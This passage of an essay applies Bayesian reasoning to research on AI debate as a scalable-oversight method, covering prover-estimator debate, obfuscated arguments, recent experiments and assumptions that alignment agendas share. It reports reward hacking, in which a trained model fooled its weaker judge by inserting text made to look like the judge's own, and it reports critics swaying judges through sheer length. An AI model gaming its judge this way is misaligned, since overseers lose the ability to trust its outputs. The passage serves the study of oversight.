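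The price is that an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small errors in the probabilities. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99 and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets only 0.37, yet no single estimate is far wrong. By contrast, if a conclusion needs any two of three independent pieces of evidence, and each has a probability of 0.9, the conclusion gets 0.97. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem false, and three of its authors later corrected it.)

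The replacement assumption A′ is therefore that most important questions have stable arguments that an AI system can find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving 2025) leaves this open. In the comments on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol does not solve her original examples. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, thought it should be a significant update for most people who knew about the problem, since they had not realised that obfuscated arguments threatened only the honest prover. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem that way, because a judge can stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Both could be right, since a theorem should change people's credences less if they already expected it.

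The prover–estimator protocol has not yet gained support on the Bayesian test, because it has led to no new prediction that came true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play the two roles on questions about long passages of text. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou deny that this refutes the framework, but they call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. The limitations they list make the second claim hard to accept, since the models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the experiment tested obfuscation. Such small models were likely to fail whether or not T is true, so the result should barely change anyone's credence in T.

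Theorists have continued to change the protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the second debater can pick subclaims that matter to the outcome knowing only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. The paper also proves a limit on the problems that such debates can settle efficiently if the protocol can only query the human judge and has no model of the judge's reasoning. If important questions turn out to lie beyond that limit, the theorem will count against T.

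The best recent evidence for T comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge assessed the solutions alone, the model learned to fool it, for example by adding text made to look as if it came from the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the unaided judge and training on the correct answers.

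The team also had to modify debate to get this success. In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which swayed the judge, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. The limit began as an ad hoc fix, but debates with it passed tests that the team had not designed it to pass. For instance, when the team weakened the judge, an extra round of debate made up for much of the damage. By the Bayesian test the change is progressive, but only modestly, because some rivals to T predict the same success. The problems were in mathematics, where answers can be checked, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself.

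Suppose a researcher gives a credence of 0.3 to T, 0.4 to the view that debate helps only on checkable tasks, and 0.3 to the view that it does not help at all. If the result has a probability of 0.6 on each of the first two views and 0.1 on the third, the researcher's credence rises to 0.4 in T and 0.53 in the second view. Kenton and colleagues say that the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

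Another rescue concerns experiments in which debate helped only some judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. They concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

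This is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues identified the condition from the same five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successes highest. They also report two measures that did not fit, and the chance that at least one of three unrelated measures would fit is about 27 per cent. They call the condition a hypothesis, and they could test it by predicting which new pairings will benefit.

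### An assumption that several agendas share

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments, a problem for debate, might equally limit amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it. In June 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that any method in which AI systems help people to supervise them could run into the same problem. If he is right, experiments that show the problem in debate should lower credence in amplification too, even though nobody tested it.

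A broader shared assumption, S, is that results on present models carry over to later ones. Irving doubts it. He says today's models can argue back and forth for only a few turns before their reasoning falls apart, whereas a superintelligent one could keep going. He also recalls an early DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

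This invented example illustrates the effect of a shared assumption, S, which has a probability of 0.8. Agendas X and Y each succeed with probability 0.5 if S is true and 0.05 if it is false, and their successes are independent given whether S is true. Each agenda therefore starts with a credence of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. Researchers then test X. A disappointing result has a probability of 0.3 if X will succeed and 0.8 if it will not.

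| | Before the test of X | After a disappointing result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results carry over to later models (S) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| X will succeed | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Y will succeed | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| At least one will succeed | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The credence in Y also falls, although nobody tested it. The disappointing result has a probability of 0.55 if S is true and 0.775 if S is false, so it lowers the credence in S to 0.74. The credence in Y is then 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.05, or 0.38. This drop is small, but repeated disappointing results produce a larger one. If researchers tested five agendas like X and all five results were disappointing, their credence in a sixth, untested agenda should fall from 0.41 to 0.24.

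Shared assumptions also limit the benefit of pursuing several agendas. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, is pursuing several lines of research, "all of which could fail", and its founders know of none that is highly likely to succeed by itself. With five independent agendas at 0.41 each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.93. If all five depend on S as X and Y do, the chance is 0.82. Adding a sixth agenda of the same kind would raise it from 0.82 to 0.84, but instead adding one that did not depend on S, with a credence of only 0.2, would raise it to 0.86.

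This favours Resolution's plan to put much of its effort into mathematical theory, which its founders think the AI companies neglect. But theory has shared assumptions too, such as that the simplified models in the proofs are enough like real training. Other premises of debate are also shared. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the things debate needs, and every other agenda that relies on people's judgements needs it too.

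### Questions to answer before a result arrives

The accounts of Dorling, Strevens and Mayo suggest four questions that researchers can answer in writing before they see a result.

1. What would the rivals predict? Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people read debates between AI systems about little-known scientific subjects. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. That supports T against the view that debate has no effect. But there were only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing, and someone who expected debate to have a small effect would not be surprised. Barnes recommends asking whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether debate beats a baseline. Most rivals to T would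 predict failure on that test, so a success would be worth much more.

2. How probable is the auxiliary? Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 0.5 in T, and every rival predicts that training small models to debate will fail. If she gave only a 0.1 chance that models this small could learn the game, failure lowers T to 0.47. If she gave it 0.8, failure lowers T to 0.17. After the result it is very easy to remember having said 0.1.

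3. Has anyone tested the auxiliary separately? Kenton and colleagues wondered why their critic stopped improving. They trained it on the correct answers simply to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognise mistakes, and the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. Guan and Hou propose something similar for their own failure, which is to train the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate and only then let it play against a prover.

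4. Have earlier setbacks had the same cause? Evasive debaters in 2020 and long-winded critics in 2026 both won by influencing the judge without being right. The view that persuading a judge is easier than finding the truth predicts both, so researchers should assess them together, like any run of failures that a single rival expected.

The first question can also show that a success supports less than it seems to. T is usually a claim about competition, in which each side improves by trying to beat the other. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques for 28 programming, logic and mathematics questions and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no significant difference, which fits the rival view that an ordinary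 critique is enough. Kenton and colleagues got worse results with a fixed critic than with one that trained alongside the solver, which favours T. The experiments differ in several ways, and Arcadia Alignment says its own results do not settle the question.

### Motivated likelihoods and missing results

Even someone who answers the questions in advance can be tempted to change the answers afterwards. Irving wrote in the discussion of his 2025 post that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". In the example above, a good result multiplies the odds on X by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and a disappointing one multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If a supporter decides after each disappointment that its probability, given that X will succeed, was 0.6 rather than 0.3, they multiply the odds by 0.75 instead.

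If X will fail, one result in five should be good. After one good result and four disappointing ones, all independent, the credence in X should have fallen from 0.41 to 0.05, but the supporter's has risen to 0.43. None of the supporter's excuses for the disappointments was outrageous, but the supporter did not reduce the weight of the good result to match. If a disappointment has a probability of 0.6 when X will succeed, a good result has a probability of only 0.4 and should multiply the odds by 2 instead of 3.5.

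Selective publication has a similar effect on unbiased readers. Suppose ten groups test X, which will fail, and get two good results and eight disappointing ones. If they publish both good results but only two of the disappointing ones, a reader who takes these four results at face value raises their credence in X from 0.41 to 0.54. All ten results would have lowered it to about 0.003.

Debate researchers do publish failures. Guan and Hou reported one, and Kenton and colleagues described two other methods that did worse than the unaided judge. But readers seldom know how many experiments nobody wrote up, or how many could not have found a problem if there was one. In comments on the 2025 post, Irving complained that most experiments since the original debate paper were too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any is hardly evidence that the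 problem is rare.

Selection can affect people as well as results. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already disagreed in about 2018 over whether good behaviour in weaker models would carry over to much stronger ones. He suspects an "evaporative cooling effect", which presumably means that researchers who doubt this tend to leave the companies and those who believe it stay. If so, widespread confidence in S among the companies' researchers is weaker evidence for S than the same confidence would be in a group without this selection.
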